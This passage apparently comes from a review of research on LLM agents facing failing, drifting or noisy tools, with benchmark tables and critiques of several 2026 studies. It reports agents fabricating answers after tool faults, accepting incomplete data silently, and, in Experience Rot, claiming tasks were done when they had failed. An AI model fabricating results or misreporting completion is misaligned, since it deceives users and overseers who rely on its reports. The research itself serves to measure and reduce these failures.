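| Incomplete or altered data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Time-out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Log-in required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stopped with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
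| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The label "fabricated" covers both failing to notice missing data and making up an answer. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows in a sales file, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. This agent failed to notice the missing rows but didn't make anything up. When an agent gives a wrong answer after being refused permission, it is more likely to have made the answer up, although it could also have made an honest mistake while trying another route.

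Models rarely add made-up details to a tool's result when the tool works. In Soni's tests, they did so in 0.1–2.4% of tasks. The two studies define fabrication differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that tool failure makes fabrication more likely.

#### Does the fault matter more than the model?

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects how an agent fails more than the choice of model does. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, compared with 3.8% for the choice of model. Both shares are small, and they depend on which faults and models the researchers included.

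Incomplete data accounts for much of the difference in fabrication rates between faults. Rates for the other eight faults range only from 6% to 16%, while rates for the four models range from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a different list of faults, the choice of model might have mattered more.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of a result matters. The researchers injected a fault at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. The effect differed between models. Partial data raised DeepSeek-V4's rate from 0% to 25%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 33% to 37%.

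The researchers call this *silent ingestion*: the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it. As evidence, they report that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. That comparison is confounded because incomplete data never causes a visible failure, so runs with incomplete data count as having no retries. Repeating the call wouldn't have helped in those runs, since the tool would have returned bad data again. The agent needed another way to check the data, such as counting the rows in the original file.

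#### What kappa measures

Kaynar and colleagues first tried to sort runs by behaviour, with labels such as "retry loop", "drift" and "fabrication". Two judge models chose the same label for 67% of 216 runs. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers use *Cohen's kappa* to measure agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Here kappa was 0.58, which implies a chance agreement of about 21%, since (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58. When the same judges compared the final answers with the true ones, they agreed on 94% of runs, for a kappa of 0.91. The researchers therefore used this comparison for their main results. It requires much less interpretation, although it captures less of what the agent did along the way, and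 two judges can still agree and both be wrong.

Kraishan's detection rates are less reliable than Kaynar and colleagues' outcomes because they depend on a judge whose agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.69. Kappa can also be misleading when a label is rare. Soni's raters agreed 95% of the time about unnecessary tool calls, but kappa was only 0.23. Nearly every run got the same label, so the raters would have agreed about 94% of the time by chance.

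### Can prompts and warnings help?

Yang and colleagues tested three added prompt instructions on six models: to check results against the agent's own knowledge and the limits of the task (*Compare*), to investigate conflicts with more tool calls (*Verify*), and to report conflicts (*Disclose*). The table shows the agents' accuracy when the tool is right and how often they adopt its result when it is wrong.

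| Tool and measure | Original prompt | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

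In web search, the Compare prompt lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the tool was right and reduced adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points when it was wrong. If losing a correct answer is as bad as adopting an error, Compare is worthwhile only when more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) = 30% of search results are wrong, and few people would keep using a search tool that unreliable. Verify is the better choice for search because it lowered accuracy there by almost nothing.

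Verification could probably achieve more in ordinary web search than it did in this test. Every altered set of search results lacked the true answer, so an agent that searched again found more support for the false one. The code executor's fault was easier to detect because it affected every number the tool printed, so an agent could expose it by running 1 + 1. That may be why Verify reduced adoption more with the code executor than with the other tools.

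In Kraishan's study, a vaguer instruction to check briefly whether each result was what they expected didn't help two Claude models, which still detected about 60% of silent faults.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the false search results and told the models to consider the labels. The models still adopted 70.3% of the errors labeled "Low", compared with 74.9% of those labeled "High" and 75.4% with no label or instruction.

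#### Remedies for different failures

In Kaynar and colleagues' study, an instruction never to state a value that didn't come from a tool cut fabrication after a refused permission from 15% to 6%. When the data was incomplete, fabrication went from 38% to 40% with the same instruction. The instruction apparently discouraged invention, but an agent that adds up half of the rows has taken all its values from a tool, so it appears to be following the rule.

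The researchers also tested a *Monitor*, a stronger model that watches the agent once an error has appeared and can tell it to change course. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the values in it appear in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In more than two thirds of these runs, the Monitor never acted because it detected no error. The program can also pass a wrong total, because a total calculated from incomplete rows still matches the rows the tool returned.

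A check for silent failures needs a relation that correct results must satisfy. In a hotel search, for example, the number of hotels with a pool plus the number without one should equal the total. If the numbers don't add up, at least one is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a system that uses such relations and withholds an answer when it detects a fault.

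At a 25% fault rate, SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. If the unguarded agent answers every task, SilentGuard prevents about 22 wrong answers per 100 tasks but also loses about 11 correct ones. Losing those correct answers is worthwhile when the agent is making payments, but perhaps not when it is suggesting restaurants.

The same study found that agents tend to give a number even after a warning. In cases with a warning, telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same permission had no effect when agents had no evidence of a fault.

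### Are wrong results worse than other problems?

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found that altering a tool's output lowered success more than the other changes they tested. They gave seven models short tasks that each required one tool call. The average success rate was 97.9% without changes and 45.5% when they altered the tool's output. It was 91.8% when they altered the tools' names or descriptions, 77.3% when they made the user's request indirect, incomplete or confusing, and 68.8% when they disturbed the tool's operation or status messages.

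Some of that loss was unavoidable. Models did worst when the altered output left out evidence, succeeding on only 14.2% of those tasks. A person examined 60 of them and found the answer at least partly recoverable in 68%, but in only 35% of the most severe cases. Even excluding these tasks, the average success rate for altered outputs would be about 56%, still the lowest of the four groups.

Zheng and colleagues then combined changes in five pairs, such as a request that contradicts itself and a tool result that contains competing answers.

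| Severity | Average with one change | Average with the more harmful change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.4% | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 50.7% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

They conclude that the effect of combining two changes can't be predicted from the effect of each, because success with both was usually lower than with the more harmful one alone. But two independent problems would also lower success this way, to roughly 56% at medium severity and 22% at heavy severity, judging by the averages. Actual success was clearly below that estimate for the medium combinations and close to it for the heavy ones.

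Individual pairs were less predictable. At medium severity, combining an incomplete request with unstable tool behaviour gave a success rate about 8 points higher than the more harmful of the two changes alone. The largest extra losses came from pairing competing tool results with either a contradictory request or tools that were hard to tell apart. Results for single models are noisy because each model attempted only 16 tasks per pair and severity. A developer would still need to test the combinations that matter for their product.

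## What happens when a tool's interface or reliability changes?

After a time-out, everything the agent knew about the tool is still true. The same call may work on the next attempt, and if it doesn't, another tool may do the job. *Tool drift* is a change in the tool that makes the agent's earlier knowledge wrong. A call that worked last week may now fail every time, or it may go through and do the wrong thing. Drift takes several forms:

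- **A renamed parameter.** A calendar service has a field called "attendees" for the people at an event, and its developers rename the field "guests".
- **A retired function.** The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, removed an encryption function called createCipher between versions 20 and 24. A program that still calls it gets an error.
- **A new and better tool.** An airline adds a tool that rebooks a passenger in one call, which used to take a search, a cancellation and a new booking. The old tools still work, so the agent has no obvious reason to look for the new one.
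- **A loss of reliability.** One of three calendar-search tools starts failing, although its name, description and arguments stay the same. This is also a persistent fault, but it counts as drift if it lasts beyond the current task, because the agent's habit of using that tool is then wrong.

A tool's price can change too, as in the benchmark CostBench.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 documented software changes, including the Node.js case, to test program repairs. Some of the other changes produce no error. For example, one Python update made the function that adds up a list of numbers more accurate, so its totals could differ slightly from those already stored in a ledger.

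### Do changed tools trouble an agent that never knew the old ones?

Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 of these servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Many of these changes were mild, such as a reworded description.

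Old server versions often no longer run, so the researchers simulated the changes. Claude Opus 4.5 edited the code of 123 servers, making one change per round. It was told to keep the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. A judge model scored each run from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
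|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.03 |

This is probably because the new versions are harder to use. Liu and colleagues describe it as a failure to adapt, but the agents had no memory of the original servers to adapt from. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. In one task, the agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, which accepted city names, the agent found every train. The edited description mentioned station codes, so the agent looked up one station in each city and missed the trains from the others.

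The choice of tasks may also favour the original servers, because the researchers kept only tasks that looked solvable with the original tools. In their check on real software history, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on current versions and 6.63 on historical ones. They take this as confirmation that evolution hurts performance, but the older versions got the lower scores, so these tasks too probably just fit the versions they were written for.

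### Relearning tools whose names move

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because its agents learn the tools before the tools change. The agent has 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_x9" and must learn what each one does by trial and error. It gets five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. In the drift condition, seven of the names move to different tools after every task. In another condition, the names stay the same but 15% of valid calls time out.

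The table shows how often each model solved all five tasks, out of 20 attempts.

| Model | Ordinary names | Meaningless names | With drift | With time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 25% | 35% |
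| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 45% | 0% | 10% |

Even the best models, which seem almost unaffected by drift, needed many more actions to deal with it. In successful runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 81 actions for the five tasks without drift and 152 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 116 to 194. Time-outs added 17 actions for Gemini and none for Claude, though they have little effect by design here, since a timed-out call doesn't count towards the limit.

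Drift removed most of the benefit of having learned the tools. Without drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 42 actions for the first task and 10 for each later one, a reduction of 32. With drift, the reduction was only 12. For Claude Sonnet 5, the reduction fell from 34 actions to 9.

The agent could have recovered in fewer calls by tracing where each tool had moved. For example, if the name that used to read files now returns a list of users, the agent can next try the name that used to list users. The seven names move in a single cycle, so following this chain finds the file reader after at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one has moved is 1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4), or about 71%. Assuming six extra calls whenever this happens, the average is 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra actions per task. Drift actually added about 19 actions per task for Gemini and about 21 for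 Claude.

Agents took the next step in the chain 11–14% of the time, barely above the roughly 11% expected from picking names at random. Toh and colleagues conclude that agents search exhaustively where they could reason. That describes the behavior fairly, but missing this pattern matters little outside the test because real updates don't rotate names among tools. The agents had also tried only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools before the first change, and they couldn't follow the chain past a tool they didn't know.

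A written memory of what each tool does raised the success rate of four models by an average of 14 points when the tools drifted, but also by 8 points when they didn't. The memory sometimes preserved mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more tasks with it but called outdated names slightly more often, 2.8 times per task compared with 2.4 without it.

### When the reliable tool changes without notice

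A tool can stop working even though its name and arguments stay the same. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule they have to infer, and the rule changes without warning. In the adapted version, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session. It has three groups of five calendar tools, which all do the same job under different names, but only one group works at any time. The others return a plain failure message, and the agent isn't told when the working group changes.

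Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saves the session and resumes three copies. In the first, B keeps working; in the second, the working group switches back to A; and in the third, it switches to C, which has never worked before. The second and third copies branch again after request 65.

The copies share the same conversation, tool order and any habits the agent has formed. An agent might do badly after request 40 because the conversation is long or because it never found group B, but either problem would also show up in the copy where nothing changes. The difference between the copies is therefore due to the shift, apart from chance, which Ye reduces by repeating the procedure from 16 separate starts.

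These are the shares of the 41st to 65th requests that the agent completed. A request counts as completed if the agent calls at least one working calendar tool, consults the other sources it needs and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an email unasked.

| Model | No shift | Back to A | On to C | Loss from the shift to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 28 points |
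| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 40 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 41 points |

GPT-5.5 used the same combination of groups throughout a period in only 9% of cases, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for the other two models. It often called several groups for one request. This wasted calls, but usually at least one of the groups worked.

Ye's main measure, *set-shifting accuracy*, penalises this. It takes the share of calendar calls that go to the working group after each shift and multiplies the shares together:

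Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

An agent that calls all three groups once per request has a share of 1/3 each time. After three shifts its Φ is 1/27, or about 0.04, even though it completes every request. GPT-5.5 had some of the lowest Φ values and the best completion rates, so Φ measures focus rather than success.

The models with a fixed routine could fail badly. In one session, DeepSeek used group A from the start and ignored both shifts. For 25 requests in a row, its calls failed and it wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from a tool that compares time zones, and drafted the invitation anyway.

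That agent had never adopted group B, so it wasn't stuck on the previously reliable tool. Ye found that 12 of 16 DeepSeek sessions and 10 of 16 Gemini sessions had settled on B before the shift to C. When those sessions missed the working group after the shift, they nearly always went back to B, which looks like an outdated habit. MiMo had settled on B in only two sessions, so it mostly had trouble finding the right tools rather than giving up the wrong ones.

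Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the instruction changed little for MiMo or Gemini. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek evidently could follow the working tool but didn't by default. In a small follow-up with these two models, a clearer failure message that described the tool as temporarily unavailable did not change Φ.

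### Better tools that agents don't look for

*Δτ-Bench* (Delta-tau-Bench; Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines tool changes that can make a task easier as well as harder. It has 1,588 customer tasks in 42 areas, 397 of them for testing, and six successive versions of a large collection of tools. Between versions, some tools get new names or formats, and others are split or merged. The old tools may stay or disappear, and some descriptions are incomplete or out of date. Every task can be completed in every version.

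An agent succeeds if it makes all the required changes to the database. Extra changes don't count against it, so the test is more lenient than τ-bench. For each task and version, a program also finds the known solution with the fewest tool calls. A successful run scores the number of calls in that solution divided by the number the agent made, capped at 1, and a failed run scores 0. If a merged tool cuts the shortest known solution from four calls to two, an agent that succeeds with four calls scores 0.5.

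| System | Tasks solved | Average efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 42.3% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 68% |

These figures combine all six versions, so they show how hard the tasks are rather than how much the changes lowered performance. The software around the model mattered a good deal, since GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher inside Codex.

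Qiao and colleagues measure adaptation by averaging the efficiency score over the tasks whose shortest solution has just become shorter (*improvement discovery*) or longer (*degradation adaptation*). Neither measure compares an agent with its own earlier performance, so a weak agent scores low on both even if it has no old habits, and an agent with no memory can score well.

Four methods let an agent store skills, which are procedures it writes down from its successful runs. All four helped on the first version. On the third and fifth versions, an agent using one of them, AutoSkill, solved fewer tasks than an agent with no skills. On tasks that had just become longer, AutoSkill and another method scored 0 in the third version, while the agent without skills scored 11.11%. One perfect run in nine would give that score, so this group of tasks may be very small.

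Outdated skills did only modest harm overall. The researchers' system, Steward, keeps a library of skills and updates the parts that a change affects. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 36.8% of tasks with updates and 33.9% with the library frozen after the first version. GPT-5.5 solved 40.8% with updates and 39.6% with the frozen library. Rebuilding the library from scratch for each version used more computation than updating it and worked less well. A frozen library may do little damage here because an agent can often see that a tool is gone, and sometimes the old tool still works.

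### When experience makes an agent worse

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested changes that are harder for agents to notice. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. A field might have a different name, or priority 1 might mean the highest priority in one version and the lowest in the other. A call in the old form gets the same reply as a correct one. If the agent writes "attendees" when the field is now "guests", the service stores an event with no participants but still confirms that it accepted the request.

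Six models did the same final task in three conditions. Some agents had no experience, some had just completed a similar task on the same version, and some had completed it on the other version. The table gives the success rates.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives the range of a value but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

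Experience is valuable when documentation is poor, but that is also when agents with outdated experience do far worse than beginners. With complete documentation, beginners usually looked up what they needed. Experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. They failed about half the time even when the tool's definition, which they already had, listed the new field. One agent noticed that a field was gone from the definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

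Agents with outdated experience did worse the more they had practiced. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Agents that kept their experience in notes or saved scripts lost 20 to 30 points, which was less than agents that still had the earlier conversation lost.

Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience:

| Added to the final task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
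|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | not reported |
| An instruction, next to the request, to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |

When the researchers put the advice to read the documentation in the system prompt instead, agents followed it in the first task but ignored it in the second, and success fell to 29%. Checking the result was the only remedy that worked in both settings, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Services might be able to fix the problem with fewer model calls by rejecting fields they don't recognise, which would turn a silent change into an explicit error, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this. Their services are also small and artificial, and every change in them is silent, so the size of the loss probably won't carry over to tools that return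 explicit errors.

### Outdated knowledge or weak ability?

An agent may score low after a tool changes because it still relies on what it learned before the change, or because it is bad at the task. The three conditions in *Experience Rot* can separate these explanations, as the following invented success rates on a changed tool illustrate.

| No experience | Experience of the new version | Experience of the old version | Likely cause of failure |
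|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 40% | Outdated knowledge |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | Weak ability, or a tool that doesn't work |
| 40% | 95% | 40% | Missing information about the new version |
| 95% | 40% | 40% | Experience of any kind makes the agent careless or confused |

Xu and colleagues' results with complete documentation fit the first row. *MCPEvol-Bench* has only the first column, so it can't detect outdated knowledge. Ye's test has the second and third columns, since the copy without a shift has current experience. But it lacks a fresh session in which group C works from the start, so it is hard to say how much of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 41-point loss comes from habit rather than an inability to find group C.

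The type of error is further evidence that outdated knowledge causes the failures. An agent with outdated knowledge should make the call that was correct before the change, whereas a weak agent should make many kinds of mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the first call followed the old version in 99% of runs when only the documentation described the change, and in 69% when the tool's definition showed it. If outdated knowledge is the cause, supplying the current facts should also fix the error, and placing the new documentation next to the request raised success to 99%.

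However, a test has to use the agent's own experience, because one built on a history the researchers wrote can miss most of the problem. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time with outdated experience, instead of 46%.

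## Which costs more when both are tested on the same tasks?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 61 points on CoShop's clothes tasks when it didn't start with the shopper's preferences, and 50 points on ToolMaze when tools broke permanently. The larger loss on CoShop doesn't show that unknown preferences hurt it more than broken tools, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and the size of each loss depends on how severe the researchers made the problem.

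A fair comparison of tool unreliability and uncertainty about user preferences needs to test both on the same tasks. Each problem also needs to occur at a sensible frequency and severity, because a researcher can make either one look worse by adding more of it.

### Noise from users and noise from tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, took tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, which includes delivery orders and in-store services. They ran the tasks unchanged, then with noise in the user's messages, and then with noise in the tools' results. *Noise* here means a change that makes a message less clear or a result less reliable but is meant to leave the task solvable. They also tested tool noise on questions that an agent answers by searching, where there is no user.

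The noise comes in ten kinds. In the researchers' examples, an airline passenger asks how many suitcases their reservation allows.

| Source | Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguity | Doesn't mention the reservation |
| User | Contradiction | Thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundancy | Asks the same question twice |
| User | Change of topic | Also asks about meals and aisle seats |
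| User | Testing limits | Asks whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable |
| Tool | Failed call | Reports that the service is unavailable |
| Tool | Incomplete result | Leaves out the cabin class |
| Tool | Wrong result | Gives first class and three bags instead of economy and one |
| Tool | Misleading remark | Adds that passengers can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundancy | Adds time stamps and log numbers |

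None of the five user examples involves a hidden preference. The passenger still wants a fact that the airline has on record, and an agent can look it up if it ignores the chatter. The wrong tool result replaces that fact with a false one, so it is very likely the harder problem for agents.

The researchers count 24 models, but their results have 25 entries, several of which are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. These are the average success rates over the 25 entries, with GPT-5.2 shown separately:

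| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench, average | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Search questions, average | 36.4% | not tested | 29.2% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| VitaBench, GPT-5.2 | 53% | 45% | 45% |

On τ²-bench, user noise lowered scores by 7.2 points and tool noise by 21.8, about three times as much. On VitaBench, the losses were nearly the same, at 7.9 points for user noise and 9.6 for tool noise. The effect of user noise was similar on both benchmarks, but tool noise lowered scores more than twice as much on τ²-bench as on VitaBench.

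Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are significantly more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise across model families and scenarios. On τ²-bench, all 25 entries support this. On VitaBench, 14 entries lost more to tool noise, five lost more to user noise, and six lost the same amount to both. The conclusion therefore rests largely on τ²-bench, where few tasks were tested. The researchers used a quarter of each benchmark, which included only about 12 of the 50 airline tasks. Every model attempted the same tasks, so averaging over many models doesn't remove the effect of chance on which tasks were chosen.

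#### How strong was each kind of noise?

The researchers chose the kinds of noise by studying logs of real conversations between users and agents. They did not copy its natural strength, though. A language model G rewrites each user message or tool result x according to a prompt θ, and the researchers searched for the prompt that does the most harm to a strong reference agent A:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that the task stays solvable,

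where L is the agent's loss of performance and "arg max" means "the θ that makes this largest". They then used the same prompt for every model they tested. They expected noise that disrupts a strong agent to disrupt others too, and it did. The model they name as an example of a reference agent, o3, lost 13 points to tool noise on τ²-bench, less than any other model.

This gives every model the same test, but it is less useful for comparing causes than for comparing models, because the result depends on how harmful the search made each kind of noise. A more harmful prompt for user messages could have reversed the order on VitaBench.

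The overall damage also depends on how often each problem occurs in real use. On τ²-bench, user noise lowers the average score by 7.2 points and tool noise lowers it by 21.8, so at the strengths tested, user noise would do more damage overall once it was about three times as common as tool noise. On VitaBench, it would have to be only 1.2 times as common. In a well-maintained product, vague or confusing requests could easily be three times as common as serious tool faults, in which case it would make sense for a developer to work on handling those requests first.

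#### Which kinds did the damage?

The averages combine very different problems, so the next table gives the average loss for each kind of noise on the retail tasks, for the 16 or 17 models with detailed results.

| User noise | Loss (points) | Tool noise | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 18 | Failed call | 40 |
| Contradiction | 14 | Incomplete result | 33 |
| Change of topic | 10 | Wrong result | 24 |
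| Redundancy | 8 | Misleading remark | 20 |
| Testing limits | 6 | Redundancy | 7 |

Redundancy did about the same harm whether it came from the user or the tool. Ambiguity, the kind of user noise closest to an unstated preference, did almost as much harm as a misleading remark from a tool. Averaging ambiguity with questions about meals and aisle seats understates the harm from uncertainty about the user.

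In Wang and colleagues' detailed results, ambiguity hurt all 17 models more than contradictions did on the retail tasks, and it also did more harm on average on the delivery tasks. Contradictions did slightly more harm on the in-store tasks, and the two did almost equal harm on the airline tasks. These results don't support the paper's description of ambiguity as having only a limited effect and contradictions as the most destructive kind of user noise.

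On the airline tasks, all 16 models' scores for ambiguous requests match their scores for misleading tool remarks to within 0.1 points. Two separate experiments would hardly ever produce that, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other. It is unclear whether the mistake also affected the overall averages.

#### Timing and reasoning

Noise did the most harm to most models when it arrived in the middle of a run. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it accepts new information readily and builds on it. They also measured the models' *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. User noise raised entropy at the first step, while tool noise kept it high from the middle of the run onwards. Part of the extra harm from tool noise might come from its timing,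 because an agent confused by the opening request still has the whole run to clear things up.

The researchers also report that reasoning models were less robust than non-reasoning models in most scenarios. But in the overall τ²-bench scores, six of the eight models that had results both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their successes to tool noise when they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 32% of its successes without reasoning and 22% with it.

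### When prices, tools or preferences change mid-task

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) changed the user's goal and the available tools partway through a task, whereas noise leaves both unchanged. It also measured how much each change required the agent to alter its plan.

The benchmark has 381 test requests of six kinds, such as finding a hotel or a restaurant. Every tool call has a price, which is separate from the price of the hotel. A basic tool carries out one step and costs a random amount between 15 and 25 units. A combined tool carries out several steps and costs the sum of their prices, plus or minus a small random amount. The agent can see the prices and has to complete the task as cheaply as possible.

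In one example, the cheapest route is two combined calls, at 40.73 + 42.67 = 83.40 units. An agent that makes three other calls for 84.33 units also completes the task, but its run doesn't count toward the main measure, *exact match*, which is the share of runs in which the agent makes exactly the cheapest sequence of calls.

Exact match is a harsh standard, and a large fall in it can mean a trivial loss for the user. Without any changes, GPT-4o found the cheapest sequence in only 14% of five-step tasks, although it gave the correct final answer in 90%. Excluding repeated and unnecessary calls, it overspent by an average of 0.23 units on tasks that cost about 100.

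The researchers then introduced four kinds of change, none of which made the task impossible:

- **Banned tool:** a tool that the agent tries to use becomes unavailable, and the agent receives an error.
- **New preferences:** the user replaces the original requirements with different ones and tells the agent.
- **New prices:** the price of every tool changes without an announcement.
- **Removed tools:** combined tools of a certain length disappear without an announcement.

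To compare the size of these changes, Liu and colleagues looked at how far each one altered the cheapest sequence of calls. They counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old sequence a into the new sequence b, and divided by the length of the longer one:

change in the plan = edits(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

A value of 0 means the old plan is still the best one, and 1 means none of it remains. The table shows this measure next to the drop in exact match.

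| Change | Does the agent receive notice? | Change in the best plan | Fall in exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | Yes | 0.54 | About 5–10 points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| New prices | No | 0.38 | About 20 points for GPT-5, almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| New preferences | Yes | 0.30 | A consistent fall for every model |
| Removed tools | No | 0.21 | Inconsistent |

Liu and colleagues put the overall loss under changing conditions at around 40%, but that figure matches only the results for price changes. Price changes lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 40 points, and GPT-5 scored 35% in the hardest price-change test, compared with about 75% on the longest tasks without changes. Banned tools lowered both models' scores far less.

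Banning a tool required the largest change of plan, but these two strong models handled it fairly well because they could see from the error that something had changed. New prices required less replanning but hurt performance more, because the agent first had to notice them without an error, as it does when a tool returns a wrong result without one. Tools were also removed without notice, but this sometimes made the task easier because the agent had fewer routes to compare.

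Among the four changes, the researchers rank new prices and banned tools as the most harmful, so new preferences are less harmful than either. This is weak evidence that uncertainty about the user matters less than trouble with tools, because the user states the new preferences in full and they change the best plan only about half as much as a banned tool does. A hidden change of preference, such as a traveller deciding on a better hotel without telling the agent, would be more comparable to a hidden change of price.

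The scores also exclude runs in which the agent never reached the goal or didn't encounter the planned number of changes. If an agent gave up after losing a tool, that run would be left out of the average instead of lowering it, so banned tools may do more harm than the scores reflect.

Several changes in one run lowered scores much more. On seven-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match fell from about 45% to nearly 10% after three price changes, and Qwen3-14B's fell to zero after two.

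### Do preferences survive a change of plan?

A tool problem can make an agent revise its plan, and the revision may drop a preference that shaped the first plan. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores the first plan and its revisions separately.

The 214 tasks cover 12 areas of everyday life and 94 tools. The agent has a record of 15 to 25 short conversations in which the user implies preferences, such as a liking for iced coffee. It writes a plan before using any tools and must update it after every tool call, including failed ones. A judge model decides whether each plan fits the preferences and whether it is sound, based on criteria such as covering the goal and putting the steps in a workable order.

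These are the averages for 15 models:

| Standard | First plan | All later updates |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the user's preferences | 51.5% | 18.8% |
| Is a sound plan | 48.1% | 10.1% |
| Both | 31.9% | 7.0% |

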